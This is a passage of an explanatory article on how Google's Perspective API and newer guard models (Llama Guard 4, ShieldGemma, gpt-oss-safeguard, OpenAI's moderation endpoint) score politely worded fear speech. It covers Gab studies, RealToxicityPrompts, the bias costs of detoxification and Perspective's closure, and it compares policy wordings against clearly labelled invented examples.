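At the common threshold of 0.7, the filter catches nearly half the hate speech and about a sixth of the fear speech, and it blocks an eighth of the ordinary posts. At a threshold of 0.5, it catches half the fear speech but also blocks 44 per cent of the ordinary posts. No threshold catches a large majority of the fear speech while letting through a large majority of the ordinary posts.

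Under the same assumptions, the AUC follows from the difference between two means:

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here μ₁ is the mean score of the posts the filter should find, μ₂ is the mean score of ordinary posts, σ is the standard deviation, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. For hate speech the means differ by 0.22 and the AUC is about 0.78. For fear speech they differ by 0.04 and the AUC is about 0.56, only slightly better than guessing.

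Real toxicity scores are not bell-shaped. They also can't exceed 1, but about 6 per cent of the hate speech scores in this example would. But the result for fear speech doesn't depend much on the assumed spread. The AUC would be 0.61 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and about 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.25.

Even 0.56 may be too high, because some of the fear posts were also labelled as hate. Suppose the fear-speech average includes those posts and they scored 0.69, like hate speech in general. The remaining 1,200 or so fear posts would then average about 0.41, below the ordinary posts, and their AUC would be about 0.42. Perspective would tend to rank a post that spread fear without hatred as less toxic than an ordinary one. The paper doesn't give separate scores for these posts, so this is only a possibility, but anyone with the data could check it.

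When most posts in a feed are ordinary, lowering the threshold can block many more ordinary posts than harmful ones. Suppose that 10,000 posts include 150 of fear speech and 200 of hate speech. With the assumed scores, a threshold of 0.7 stops about 26 fear posts, 96 hateful posts and 1,200 ordinary ones. A threshold of 0.5 stops about 78 fear posts, 166 hateful posts and 4,250 ordinary ones. The lower threshold therefore stops 52 more fear posts and 70 more hateful ones, but also blocks about 3,000 more ordinary posts.

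A real feed would also contain posts on subjects other than race and religion, and most of those would score lower than the ordinary posts in the labelled set. If about 19 per cent of ordinary posts scored above 0.5, as in the large Gab sample, the lower threshold would block about 1,900 of them. But much of that improvement would come from posts on unrelated subjects. Among posts that discuss Muslims, Jews or immigrants, the filter would be nearly as bad as before at distinguishing a frightening claim from an ordinary argument.

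### Who shares fear speech, and who believes it

For the rest of the study, Saha and colleagues trained a language model on the labelled posts and used it to identify fear and hate in millions of others. The best version had a macro F1 of 0.63, while a much simpler method based on which words a post contained reached 0.56. They kept only the labels with the highest confidence scores, leaving about 400,000 fear posts and 700,000 hate posts. When experts checked a small sample, a little over 70 per cent of the labels were right. If that holds for the whole set, more than 100,000 of the fear posts may be mislabelled.

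The most common subjects among the machine-labelled fear posts were violence by Muslims and Jewish control of the media, at about 10 per cent each. Another 7 per cent were about a supposed genocide of white South Africans, a claim that later appeared in the chatbot Grok's replies.

The team looked at the 500 most active users who, according to the model, had never posted fear or hate speech, and kept the 179 who followed at least one prolific poster of each. These 179 users reposted about four times as many fear posts as hate posts, with averages of 1.10 and 0.28 per user. Fear speech made up about 1.5 per cent of the posts from the accounts they followed, and hate speech 2 per cent. After adjusting for how much of each they could have seen, they reposted fear speech about five times as often as hate speech.

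These averages amount to roughly 200 reposts of fear speech and 50 of hate speech across the whole group, and a few users could have made many of them. The group was also not a cross-section of Gab's users, because the team selected people who had posted no fear speech or hate speech of their own. Such people might avoid sharing hate speech, but the same could be true of fear speech, so the selection doesn't obviously favour either kind.

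Gab's users are also not a cross-section of the public. In *Inside the Right-Leaning Echo Chambers*, Lima, Reis and colleagues (2018) estimated the politics of Gab users whose Twitter accounts they could find, and conservatives outnumbered liberals by about two to one. Around 35 per cent of the users in their data followed at least one of 29 people listed as extremists by two American organisations that monitor extremism. This audience may find a claim about an immigrant invasion plausible even if another would find it absurd.

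Posts across the whole site show a similar but weaker pattern. Fear posts received about five reposts each and hate posts about three. About 18 per cent of fear posts got at least one repost, compared with 11 to 13 per cent of hate posts and posts overall.

To test belief directly, the team showed people on Amazon Mechanical Turk 100 pairs of posts, each with one fear speech post and one hate speech post, and asked which they believed more. Nine people judged each pair, and the majority chose the fear speech post in 69 pairs, well above the 50 expected by chance. But many hate speech posts make no claim that a reader could believe. Almost any factual claim would seem more believable than the paper's first example of hate speech, a string of insults telling somebody to leave the writer's timeline.

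The 69 pairs show only that people found fear speech more credible than hate speech, which is a fairly weak test. They don't show that people found the fear posts credible in themselves, or that politeness made them credible. To test the effect of politeness, researchers could write the same frightening claim once in calm language and once with insults, then show the two versions to different readers.

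### Did low toxicity make it spread?

Saha and colleagues attribute the wider spread of fear speech to its "nontoxic and argumentative nature". Some of their results don't fit this explanation well.

Low toxicity alone can't explain why people shared fear speech more than other posts. If it could, ordinary posts would have spread at least as well, but fear posts received about five reposts each, while the average for all Gab posts was around two. Hate posts, which were much more toxic, were also reposted more than average. Research on other platforms also links toxicity with greater engagement. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent there, and a study of Twitter in which toxic conversations attracted more replies.

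The paper also compares 479 users who posted a great deal of fear speech with 483 who posted a great deal of hate speech. The fear group had more followers, were more central in the network and got more reposts from ordinary users. The team checked that the two groups posted about as often and over a similar number of months. But fear speech made up only 4 per cent of the fear group's 2.6 million posts, and hate speech about 9 per cent of the hate group's 2 million. People may have followed the fear group for its other posts, or because its members were already well known. A larger analysis of about 9,200 users found that those with more fear posts tended to have more followers, and those with more hate posts fewer, but the same alternative explanations could apply.

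The comparison left out about 445 users who posted a lot of both fear and hate speech. According to the paper's supplement, these users had about as many followers as those in the fear group, and ordinary users reposted and replied to them even more. So posting a lot of hate speech did not drive ordinary users away, at least when the same person also posted a lot of fear speech. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that users win an audience by avoiding toxicity.

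Subject matter may explain part of the difference. Ordinary users reposted a typical fear topic about 1,000 times and a typical hate topic about 500 times, but the most successful hate topic, calls to deport illegal immigrants, received about 1,100 reposts. Many fear posts also linked to what looked like news or described a recent crime, and people share news for reasons unrelated to its tone. A better test would compare fear and hate posts about the same event, from users with similar numbers of followers.

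The team also ran its model on posts from Twitter and Facebook. The model labelled some 400,000 of about 4.1 million tweets as fear speech and only 31,000 as hate speech. On 73 white supremacist Facebook pages, it found about 10,000 fear speech posts and 196 hate speech posts. Saha and colleagues take this as a sign that Twitter and Facebook removed hate speech and left fear speech in place.

That may well be right, but the method favoured this result. The team found the tweets by searching for keywords from its list of fear-speech topics, so fear speech was bound to be common among them. The model also had to be more than 90 per cent confident to label a post as hate speech, but only 70 per cent for fear speech. Because the model was trained on Gab posts, it may have missed hate speech worded more carefully for a stricter site. Researchers would need to see the posts the platforms deleted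 to find out what moderation removes.

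## Perspective API in the making and testing of language models

The WhatsApp and Gab studies ran Perspective on messages that people had written. Developers and researchers have also used it to clean the text that language models learn from and to test the text that models write. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 research papers that used or studied Perspective.

| Main use of Perspective | Papers |
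|---|---|
| A baseline in research on detecting abuse | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Measuring online discussion | 50 |
| Filtering training data | 29 |
| None: the paper is a critique of Perspective | 18 |

Evaluation and filtering together account for 90 papers, a little over a third. These counts are rough because one author sorted the papers, mostly from short extracts, and a language model given the same extracts agreed on the type of use 80 per cent of the time. The filtering category also seems broad, since it includes AustroTox, a set of Austrian comments for detecting offensive language, and Conversations Gone Awry, a study of discussions that turn hostile. Neither is a corpus for training a chatbot.

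A count of papers can't show how many commercial models depended on Perspective, but in a 2023 Tech Brew interview, *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*, Jigsaw manager Lucy Vasserman said that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all tested models with it. According to the article's introduction, these companies also used it to reduce harmful training data, but in the interview itself Vasserman describes this only as something a developer might do. The evidence for filtering is stronger for Google and DeepMind, whose own papers report it.

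Outside researchers also ran large tests. *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) used Perspective to score more than half a million of the chatbot's answers. The scoring happened after ChatGPT had produced the answers, so it did not affect what users saw.

### Did a chatbot use it as a live filter?

No published evidence shows that a widely used chatbot ran Perspective on its answers before users saw them. A Google guide for developers recommends it as a ready-made filter for a model's inputs and outputs but names no product that followed this advice. Salesforce doesn't identify the classifier behind its toxicity scores. Vasserman told Tech Brew that developers were using Perspective to keep their models from being toxic in conversation, but when asked for examples, she described testing and data filtering. Companies rarely publish the details of their filters, so some may have used Perspective this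 way without saying so.

The closest documented case is a small experiment at Google DeepMind. In *Recourse for Reclamation*, Chien, McKee and colleagues (2024) asked 30 volunteers from inside the company to chat about identity with its language model Chinchilla. If an answer scored 0.35 or more on Perspective, the volunteer instead saw a stock reply ending in "I don't know". This happened an average of 4.8 times per conversation, and conversations averaged 24 messages. The team had set the threshold low so that the filter would trigger often.

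A threshold of 0.35 would flag about 79 per cent of fear speech posts like those on Gab, but also 73 per cent of ordinary posts, if scores follow the bell curves assumed in the Gab example.

Chien's team also tried a version that let users look at blocked answers scoring below 0.7, and users chose to look every time they had the option. This version removed common words from the answer, scored every remaining run of two or three words, and used the highest score. This method can find insults, which often fit into three words, but it would probably miss the remark about the Varrin and the town, because no three words of it are alarming on their own.

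### How RealToxicityPrompts works

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) introduced the best-known way of testing a model with Perspective in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, choosing equal numbers from four bands of toxicity scores. They cut each sentence in half and kept the first half as a prompt. A model continues each prompt 25 times, using up to 20 tokens, and Perspective scores every continuation.

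Two figures summarise the results. Expected maximum toxicity takes the worst of the 25 scores for each prompt and averages these over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more. If $s_{ij}$ is the score of continuation $j$ of prompt $i$, and there are $N$ prompts, then

$$\text{expected maximum toxicity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\, s_{ij}$$

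The following example has two prompts and three continuations of each. **The texts and scores are invented.**

| Prompt | Continuation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The Varrin family next door | keeps bees and sells the honey. | 0.03 |
| | is as filthy and stupid as the rest. | 0.91 |
| | has a son at the university. | 0.04 |
| By next spring the Varrin | hope to finish the bridge. | 0.02 |
| | will run the council and take our homes. | 0.28 |
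| | will have enough men to attack us first. | 0.34 |

The worst scores, 0.91 and 0.34, average to an expected maximum toxicity of 0.625. One of the two prompts has a continuation that scores above 0.5, so toxicity probability is 0.5. That probability comes entirely from the insult, while the prediction that the Varrin will attack counts as safe.

Suppose the developer then retrains the model, and instead of the insult it writes that the family next door "is the first of hundreds, and none of us will be safe". This continuation scores 0.30. Expected maximum toxicity falls to 0.32 and toxicity probability falls to zero. Both figures have improved even though three of the six continuations now spread fear, up from two.

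Real fear speech would not always score this low, and a model that imitated Gab's fear posts would often score above 0.5. But many ordinary Gab posts would too, and taking the highest of 25 scores makes false positives more likely. If a harmless continuation has a 5 per cent chance of scoring above 0.5, and the errors are independent, there is a 72 per cent chance that at least one of 25 harmless continuations will do so. A high result could therefore mean that the model insulted a group, spread fear about it or merely mentioned it.

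The texts are also limited to 20 tokens, or roughly 15 words. The remark about the Varrin and the town has 28 words, so a model could not finish it within the limit. The test therefore provides little evidence about arguments that become alarming over several sentences.

Perspective was also less reliable on machine-written text. Gehman and colleagues judged 100 web documents and 100 texts by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The correlation between their judgements and Perspective's scores was 0.83 for the web documents and 0.65 for the GPT-2 texts.

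RealToxicityPrompts exposed a real problem at the time. GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation for half of the prompts that Perspective rated as non-toxic. Researchers wanted to lower that number, and the test was an easy way to measure progress. *GLaM* (2021), which describes a large Google model, used the same prompts, and HELM included a version with five continuations for each of 1,000 prompts.

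### The same text, scored again

Jigsaw kept retraining Perspective, often without announcing it, so the same text could get different scores at different times. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the RealToxicityPrompts collection in February 2023. They report that 49 per cent fewer prompts were labelled toxic, although their counts, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give a fall of 46 per cent. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic.

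Some of the old labels were wrong. The 2020 version gave a toxicity score of 0.87 to the start of a sentence introducing Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, and the 2023 version gave it 0.01. The score for the opening "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11. These are among the most extreme changes, and nobody checked all 10,000 by hand, but they suggest that part of the fall came from Perspective improving.

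Even an improvement to Perspective makes it misleading to compare new scores with old ones. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of the 37 models then in HELM. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 of them, and this shifted 24 places in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd when its share fell from 10.7 to 9.0 per cent. UDDIA, a method published only months earlier, had an expected maximum toxicity of 33.2 per cent in its original paper and 23.6 per cent when rescored. Anyone who tested a new method with the latest Perspective and copied older methods' results from their papers would have made the new method look better than it was.

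This also affects the fear-speech studies. The WhatsApp and Gab averages may come from different versions of Perspective, so the difference between them isn't evidence of a difference between the platforms. Comparisons within each study are safer if the team scored all its texts at around the same time. A current version might change the average for every kind of message and widen or narrow the gap between fear speech and ordinary messages.

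### When one classifier filters, labels and grades

Some developers used Perspective at several stages of building a model, which hides mistakes. Suppose a collection of training text contains 100 insults to the Varrin, 100 frightening claims about them and 100 harmless texts in a dialect that the classifier mistakes for rudeness. The developer deletes every text that scores above a threshold, which removes 90 of the insults, 10 of the frightening claims and 60 of the harmless texts.

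If the developer checks the remaining text with the same classifier and threshold, the classifier will flag nothing, because the developer has already deleted everything it flags. A human reader would still find 10 insults and 90 frightening claims, and could discover that the developer had also deleted 60 harmless texts.

The developer then uses the classifier to label examples of good and bad writing, and trains the model to imitate the good ones. The classifier labels most of the frightening claims as good and much of the harmless dialect as bad. Finally, the classifier grades the finished model. The model scores well when it writes calm warnings about the Varrin and loses no points for having forgotten the dialect, and the developer sees no number that looks wrong at any stage.

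Hartmann and colleagues argue that this circularity occurred across the field, and they cite DExperts as one example. They base their argument on published accounts of how people built and tested models. They did not measure how much the circularity distorted any particular model.

Perspective makes mistakes often enough to matter when it is used to build and test language models. In a study that Hartmann and colleagues cite, researchers compared its scores with human judgements of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress, and the F1 score was only 0.33 even at the best threshold. Other studies they review found that it detected antisemitism only at a basic level and missed implicit hate, which is hostility to a group conveyed without slurs, insults or open threats. *Toxic Bias*, by Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, found that it rated German text as more toxic than text in other languages.

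Perspective still outperformed academic hate-speech models in realistic tests. Jigsaw also published more about Perspective's flaws than most companies do about those of their own products, so this long list doesn't show that Perspective was worse than its commercial rivals.

In an early attempt to avoid part of the circularity, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), by Johannes Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind, used a separate classifier to filter a model's outputs, so that Perspective would not both filter the outputs and evaluate them. But the classifier was trained on Civil Comments, a dataset Jigsaw had helped create, so it had learned a similar definition of toxicity. The team chose Perspective to filter the training data because it "most closely matches the target in automatic evaluation". This was a sensible way to improve the test score, but the data filter and the test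 then shared the same errors. The most independent check was a panel of human raters, whose judgements changed the interpretation of the low scores.

### Lower scores, and what they cost

Welbl and colleagues trained versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, a large collection of web pages, after deleting every page that scored above a toxicity threshold. A threshold of 0.2 kept 85 per cent of the pages, and one of 0.05 kept 22 per cent. With non-toxic prompts, toxicity probability fell from 0.44 for the ordinary model to 0.17 for the most strictly filtered one. Also filtering that model's outputs lowered it to 0.01.

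Human raters agreed that the filtered models were less toxic. But after strong filtering, most of the continuations that scored above 0.75 on Perspective were false positives. For the model with the strictest data filter, 30 per cent of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay". At that point, lowering the score further would mostly have taught the model to avoid that word.

The strictest filter also made the model worse at predicting text, to about the level of an unfiltered model a third of its size. Prediction worsened more for text about actresses than about actors, more for text about minority ethnic groups than about European Americans, and more for tweets in African-American English than in what the researchers call White-Aligned English.

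Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found a similar pattern with GPT-2 and four other ways of reducing toxicity:

- further training on non-toxic text;
- PPLM, which adjusts the model's internal state as it writes, following a toxicity classifier;
- GeDi, which combines the model's word probabilities with those of a second, smaller model;
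- output filtering, which generates ten continuations and keeps the least toxic.

The researchers measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. PPLM multiplied it by 2.1 for harmless tweets in White-Aligned English and by 4.3 for harmless tweets that mentioned a minority identity. Before any detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-Aligned English. At GeDi's strongest setting, it was almost 400 times as high, though most developers would have noticed that the model had stopped working at such an extreme setting.

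Perplexity can't measure the effects of output filtering, because filtering leaves the model unchanged. Xu and colleagues therefore asked crowdworkers to compare continuations of 100 prompts, half of them in African-American English. All four detoxification methods did worse on those prompts, and the detoxified models tended to change the subject.

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments used to train classifiers. Crowdworkers unfamiliar with the dialect often misread it as rude, and much online abuse mentions minorities, so classifiers learn to associate both the dialect and the names of minority groups with toxicity. They also mention Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that would discuss Christianity but not Islam.

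How much fear speech a toxicity filter leaves in the training data depends on its threshold. A filter set at 0.7 would leave most of it. Welbl's mildest filter removed everything above 0.2, and with the scores assumed in the Gab example, it would have deleted about 94 per cent of the fear posts and 91 per cent of the ordinary ones. The remaining data would have contained fewer frightening claims about Muslims, but also fewer news reports, arguments and corrections about them. Web pages are usually longer and milder than Gab posts, so a frightening paragraph in a sober article could still get through.

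Both studies used models that were much smaller than today's chatbots and lacked the later training that teaches a chatbot to refuse requests. The studies are good evidence of how toxicity scores can damage a model, but they can't show how much of that damage remains in current products.

### The closure and the archive

After 31 December 2026, nobody outside Jigsaw will be able to get a new score from Perspective. Jigsaw attributes this to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind. It offers no help with moving to another service and stopped accepting requests for access or larger quotas after February 2026.

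Websites that moderate comments with Perspective will have to replace it. The closure probably matters less to people using chatbots, since no major chatbot is known to have depended on it for live filtering. Researchers will no longer be able to repeat old experiments. They won't be able to run RealToxicityPrompts in its original form on a new model, or check, as Pozzobon's team did, whether a surprising result came from the model or the classifier.

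Hartmann and colleagues archived Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts and almost two million entries from Civil Comments. They collected the scores between May and August 2026. For each text, the archive holds an identifier, the date of the request and scores for toxicity and five other attributes. Users must get the texts themselves from the original datasets, and some may no longer be available. The scores come from Perspective as it was in mid-2026, so they can't be used to reproduce the output of the versions used in the WhatsApp and Gab papers.

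None of the 77 datasets is identified as a fear-speech dataset, and the list includes neither the WhatsApp messages nor the labelled Gab posts. Some of the datasets probably contain fear speech under other names. One entry combines about 14,000 texts from Indian hate-speech datasets, without listing which ones. Another is HateXplain, about 19,000 posts from Twitter and Gab, which some of Saha's team helped to build. Its posts are labelled for hateful and offensive language but not for fear. Researchers could add fear labels to those posts and compare them with the saved scores.

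Scoring the original Gab posts would be more direct, and there are only about 10,000 of them, compared with 5.9 million. Someone who still has access to Perspective could score them before the end of December and publish the score of each post. Readers could then calculate the AUC and the effect of every threshold that the 2023 paper left out.

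## Current guard models and moderation services

Developers still have many alternatives after Perspective's closure. Most of them sort text into categories of harm, such as hate or self-harm, or check it against a written policy, rather than relying on a single toxicity score. A written policy could matter a great deal for fear speech because it can forbid frightening falsehoods even when they are politely worded. This works only if the policy mentions such falsehoods and the model applies it correctly.

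### From one score to a written policy

Perspective returned scores for several attributes, but Hartmann and colleagues write in their critique of the service that later work used only the toxicity score. They also complain that Jigsaw defined each attribute in one sentence and never explained how the attributes differed.

Other tools were built around categories such as hate and violence. A company defines each category, has people label thousands of examples, and trains a classifier on the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says a weakness of this method is that the classifier "never actually sees the safety policy". It has to infer the rules from the labelled examples. If nearly all the examples of hate are insults, the classifier will learn to detect insults, even if the written definition is much wider. The company also has to retrain the classifier whenever it changes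 a definition.

A guard model is a language model that judges whether a text breaks a safety policy included in its prompt. Some guard models use a standard list of categories that they were trained on. Others accept a developer's own policy and may write out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select content for closer review by Safety Reasoner, an internal model that applies a detailed policy. OpenAI says that Safety Reasoner also classifies model outputs as part of the safeguards for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and that safety reasoning has used up to 16 per cent of total compute in some launches.

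### Four current systems

OpenAI's *Moderation* describes a free service that checks text and images for 13 kinds of harm. Developers can submit any text, or request scores together with a chatbot's answer. If an application shows the answer as the model writes it, the scores arrive only after the answer is complete, when the user may already have read it. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals rather than block content automatically, since even a refusal can be flagged for discussing a harmful subject.

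OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives accuracy figures from the model's release in September 2024. They are measured in AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average precision as the threshold falls and recall rises. A perfect classifier scores 1. A classifier that guesses at random scores the share of harmful texts in the test set, which OpenAI doesn't publish. The model's score of 0.79 for hate is impressive if 5 per cent of the texts were hateful, but much less so if 60 per cent were.

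Meta released Llama Guard 4 in April 2025. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes it as the company's latest safeguard model. Its prompt contains a list of categories, the conversation, and an instruction to classify only the last message. When that message is a chatbot's answer, the prompt also includes the user's question, which helps because an answer such as "yes, all of them" can be harmless or harmful depending on the question. The model outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and lists the categories that an unsafe message violates. Developers can rewrite the category descriptions.

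NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview* reproduces Meta's test results. In English, the model caught 69 per cent of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 11 per cent of safe ones. Both figures are averages over 13 categories, so they don't show how well the model detects hate. Across seven other languages, including Hindi, it caught only 43 per cent of unsafe answers.

According to Google's *Model Page*, ShieldGemma is a family of English-language guard models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Each model takes a user's message, optionally a chatbot's answer, and a guideline, then outputs "Yes" if the text violates the guideline or "No" if it doesn't. Developers can use the probability of "Yes" as a score. Google DeepMind's *ShieldGemma 2* describes the successor as an image safety model, so the first version is still the one for text.

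OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 for anyone to download. It takes a developer's policy and the text to be judged, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. In OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the larger version applied several policies at once and got every label right for 46.3 per cent of the texts. One wrong label made the whole text count as an error, so this score understates the model's accuracy on individual policies. For example, with five policies and independent errors, a model that was right 86 per cent of the time on each policy would score about 47 per cent. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies it used.

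| System | What it reads | Categories | What it returns | Published accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Text and images | 13, fixed | A flag, plus a verdict and score for each category | AUPRC of 0.79 for hate, 0.71 for hate with threats, 0.875 for violence |
| Llama Guard 4 | A conversation, images and a category list | 14, editable | "Safe" or "unsafe", with category codes | English recall of 0.69, F1 of 0.61 |
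| ShieldGemma (27B) | A message, an optional answer and a guideline | 4 | "Yes" or "No", or a probability | Best F1 of 0.76 on chatbot answers |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | A policy and a text | Whatever the developer writes | A verdict with reasoning | 46.3% fully correct under several policies |

These figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the systems. But Google and OpenAI both reported F1 scores on the same two public datasets, though they applied different policies. On a moderation dataset that OpenAI released in 2022, ShieldGemma scored 0.81 and gpt-oss-safeguard scored 0.83. On ToxicChat, a set of questions people asked a chatbot, ShieldGemma scored 0.73 and gpt-oss-safeguard scored 0.79.

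Google reports that an older version of OpenAI's endpoint scored 0.79 on the first dataset but only 0.25 on ToxicChat. A good result on one kind of text may therefore be weak evidence of performance on another. None of these developers reports a result for fear speech.

### One passage and nine definitions

Suppose that someone asks a chatbot why house prices in their town are rising, and the answer ends with this invented passage:

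> Wherever the Varrin have reached a third of a town, the other families have lost their homes within ten years. Here they passed a quarter last spring. More of them join the electoral roll every month, and after the next election nobody will be able to stop it.

The claims about other towns and the electoral roll are also assumed to be false. The table compares the passage with the wording of the published categories. It doesn't show test results, and a model could flag a passage that its definitions don't cover or miss one that they do.

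| Category | Key wording | Does it cover the passage? |
|---|---|---|
| Hate, OpenAI's endpoint | "expresses, incites, or promotes hate" based on ethnicity and other traits | Depends on whether causing fear promotes hate |
| Hate, Llama Guard 4 model card | "demean or dehumanize people" because of such traits | Probably not |
| Hate, Meta's sample prompt | Also bars content that "perpetuates negative stereotypes" | Probably |
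| Hate, ShieldGemma | "dehumanizing/belittling/vilifying" because of such traits | Depends on what counts as vilifying |
| Hate with threats, OpenAI's endpoint | Must include "violence or serious harm towards the targeted group" | No |
| Violence, OpenAI's endpoint | "depicts death, violence, or physical injury" | No |
| Violent crimes, Llama Guard 4 | "enable, encourage, or endorse" such crimes | No |
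| Defamation, Llama Guard 4 | Verifiably false and likely to harm "a living person's reputation" | No |
| Elections, Llama Guard 4 | "factually incorrect information about electoral systems and processes" | Depends on what the last sentence implies |

The four definitions of hate lead to three different results for this passage. "Demean" hardly fits, because the passage doesn't call the Varrin stupid, dirty or less than human. If anything, it describes them as alarmingly good at getting what they want. "Negative stereotypes" fits much better, since the passage attributes the same harmful behaviour to the Varrin in every town.

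Both of those wordings are for Llama Guard. A developer who uses the model card's definition has a narrower policy than one who copies Meta's sample prompt, and may not realise it. Meta's prompt format also allows category names without descriptions, in which case the prompt's only policy on this subject is the word "Hate". Google's page is also inconsistent. Its sample prompt for ShieldGemma defines hate speech in nearly the same words as OpenAI, while its list of guidelines has the longer version that includes "vilifying".

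OpenAI's category for hate with threats doesn't cover most fear speech because it requires violence or serious harm towards the targeted group, whereas fear speech usually describes harm that the group will supposedly do to others. A message claiming that the Varrin are about to attack would fit OpenAI's general violence category, which doesn't depend on who attacks whom. But a news report from a war would fit it too, and a developer who blocked everything in that category would also block many history lessons.

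The passage proposes no crime, so it also falls outside Llama Guard's violent-crime category. A more extreme text that described an attack on the Varrin as self-defence might fall within it, because Meta's sample prompt bars content that "excuses" violent crimes (the model card uses "endorse"), and such a text would arguably excuse the attack. The line "Nobody will be able to stop it" is far from excusing one.

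The Defamation category covers only demonstrably false claims about individuals. It would apply if the passage added a false claim that a named mayor had taken bribes to register Varrin voters, but not if it made the same claim about every Varrin in the country. OpenAI's endpoint and ShieldGemma have no category for defamation or election falsehoods.

The elections category is the hardest to apply. If the passage implies that Varrin are registering illegally, it gives false information about how the electoral roll works. If it means that many eligible Varrin are registering, the false claim is about population size. Readers can take it either way, and a hostile reader will probably choose the more alarming reading.

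### Tests on implicit hate

Tests on implicit hate are the closest thing to a test on fear speech. ToxiGen, a 2022 dataset, contains many sentences generated by a language model that attack minorities without using slurs. One is phrased like a research finding and ties people's worth to how dark their skin is.

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial moderation services using 7,800 ToxiGen sentences and 33,000 texts from the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), a collection of real posts with implied stereotypes. Half of each set was hateful and half harmless.

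| Service | ToxiGen: hate missed | ToxiGen: false alarms | SBIC: hate missed | SBIC: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 52% | 7% | 25% | 13% |
| Google Natural Language | 36% | 39% | 22% | 50% |
| Microsoft Azure | 64% | 16% | 42% | 32% |
| OpenAI's endpoint | About 54% | 6% | 53% | 9% |
| Perspective | 75% | 1% | 55% | 22% |

OpenAI's figure of 54 per cent is a correction. The paper prints 33.2 per cent, but also gives the service an accuracy of 70.3 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5.6 per cent. Since the set was half hateful, the overall error rate of 29.7 per cent must be the average of the two kinds of error:

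$$\frac{5.6 + x}{2} = 29.7, \qquad x = 53.8$$

The paper's F1 score for OpenAI on ToxiGen also fits a miss rate of about 54 per cent and doesn't fit 33.

The services did better on Civil Comments, where the hate is mostly explicit. Amazon missed 8 per cent of it, Perspective 21 per cent and OpenAI 26 per cent. Google's low miss rates in the table are less useful than they look, because it also flagged many harmless sentences. It flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless.

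Perspective missed 75 per cent of the hateful sentences in ToxiGen, although its AUC of 0.83 means it usually gave a hateful sentence a higher score than a harmless one. OpenAI's AUC was 0.87. Both services could distinguish much of the implicit hate from harmless text, but the cutoff was too high to flag it.

This is a much better ranking than the AUC of about 0.56 that the Gab averages imply for fear speech. But ToxiGen is an easier test. Hartmann and colleagues kept only sentences that every annotator had labelled the same way. The Gab annotators often disagreed about fear speech, and the ordinary posts on Gab could contain slurs and propaganda. The audit's results for HateXplain, which contains posts from Twitter and Gab, look more like the Gab study. Perspective wrongly flagged 42 per cent of the harmless posts in HateXplain, and OpenAI's endpoint wrongly flagged 41 per cent.

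To find out why the services made mistakes, the researchers used SHAP, which estimates how much each word contributed to a score. Cheerful words such as "lucky", "brave" and "health" led the services to miss hateful sentences, and group names such as "gay" and "muslim" led them to flag harmless ones. Earlier tests of Perspective had also found this problem with group names.

Some of the texts that the audit counted as missed hate speech may not have been hateful. Two of the researchers reread a sample of the misclassified texts from ToxiGen and HateXplain. Of those that OpenAI's endpoint had let through, they judged 12 per cent not hateful and were unsure about another 18 per cent. The audit ran between March and August 2024, just before OpenAI released its current moderation model, so its figures for OpenAI apply to the previous one.

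There is less evidence on guard models. *HatePrototypes* (2025) tested two small ones, a version of Llama Guard with 1 billion parameters and BLOOMz-Guard, with 3 billion. BLOOMz-Guard's own verdicts scored 49.49 out of 100 on a collection of implicit hate. The score rose to 60.92 when the researchers ignored the verdicts and compared the model's internal representation of each text with those of representative hateful and harmless examples. The representations therefore contained information about implicit hate that the verdicts didn't reflect. Both models are much smaller than Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard, so the low scores may not apply to those.

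Neither the audit nor *HatePrototypes* measured fear speech directly, and implicit hate is an imperfect substitute. The ToxiGen sentence about skin colour ranks people by worth, which is demeaning, so Llama Guard 4's definition of hate clearly covers it. The Varrin passage contains no such ranking. A guard model could learn to recognise claims of inferiority, do very well on ToxiGen, and still let through a warning that a minority is taking over the town.

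### Has the problem been overtaken?

Perspective gives polite fear speech low scores because Jigsaw asked raters about rudeness, and developers using the service can't change that question. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a developer can write a rule that an answer breaks the policy if it presents an ethnic or religious group as a danger to other people's homes, safety or way of life. This rule covers the Varrin passage, and the developer needs no labelled examples or retraining to apply it.

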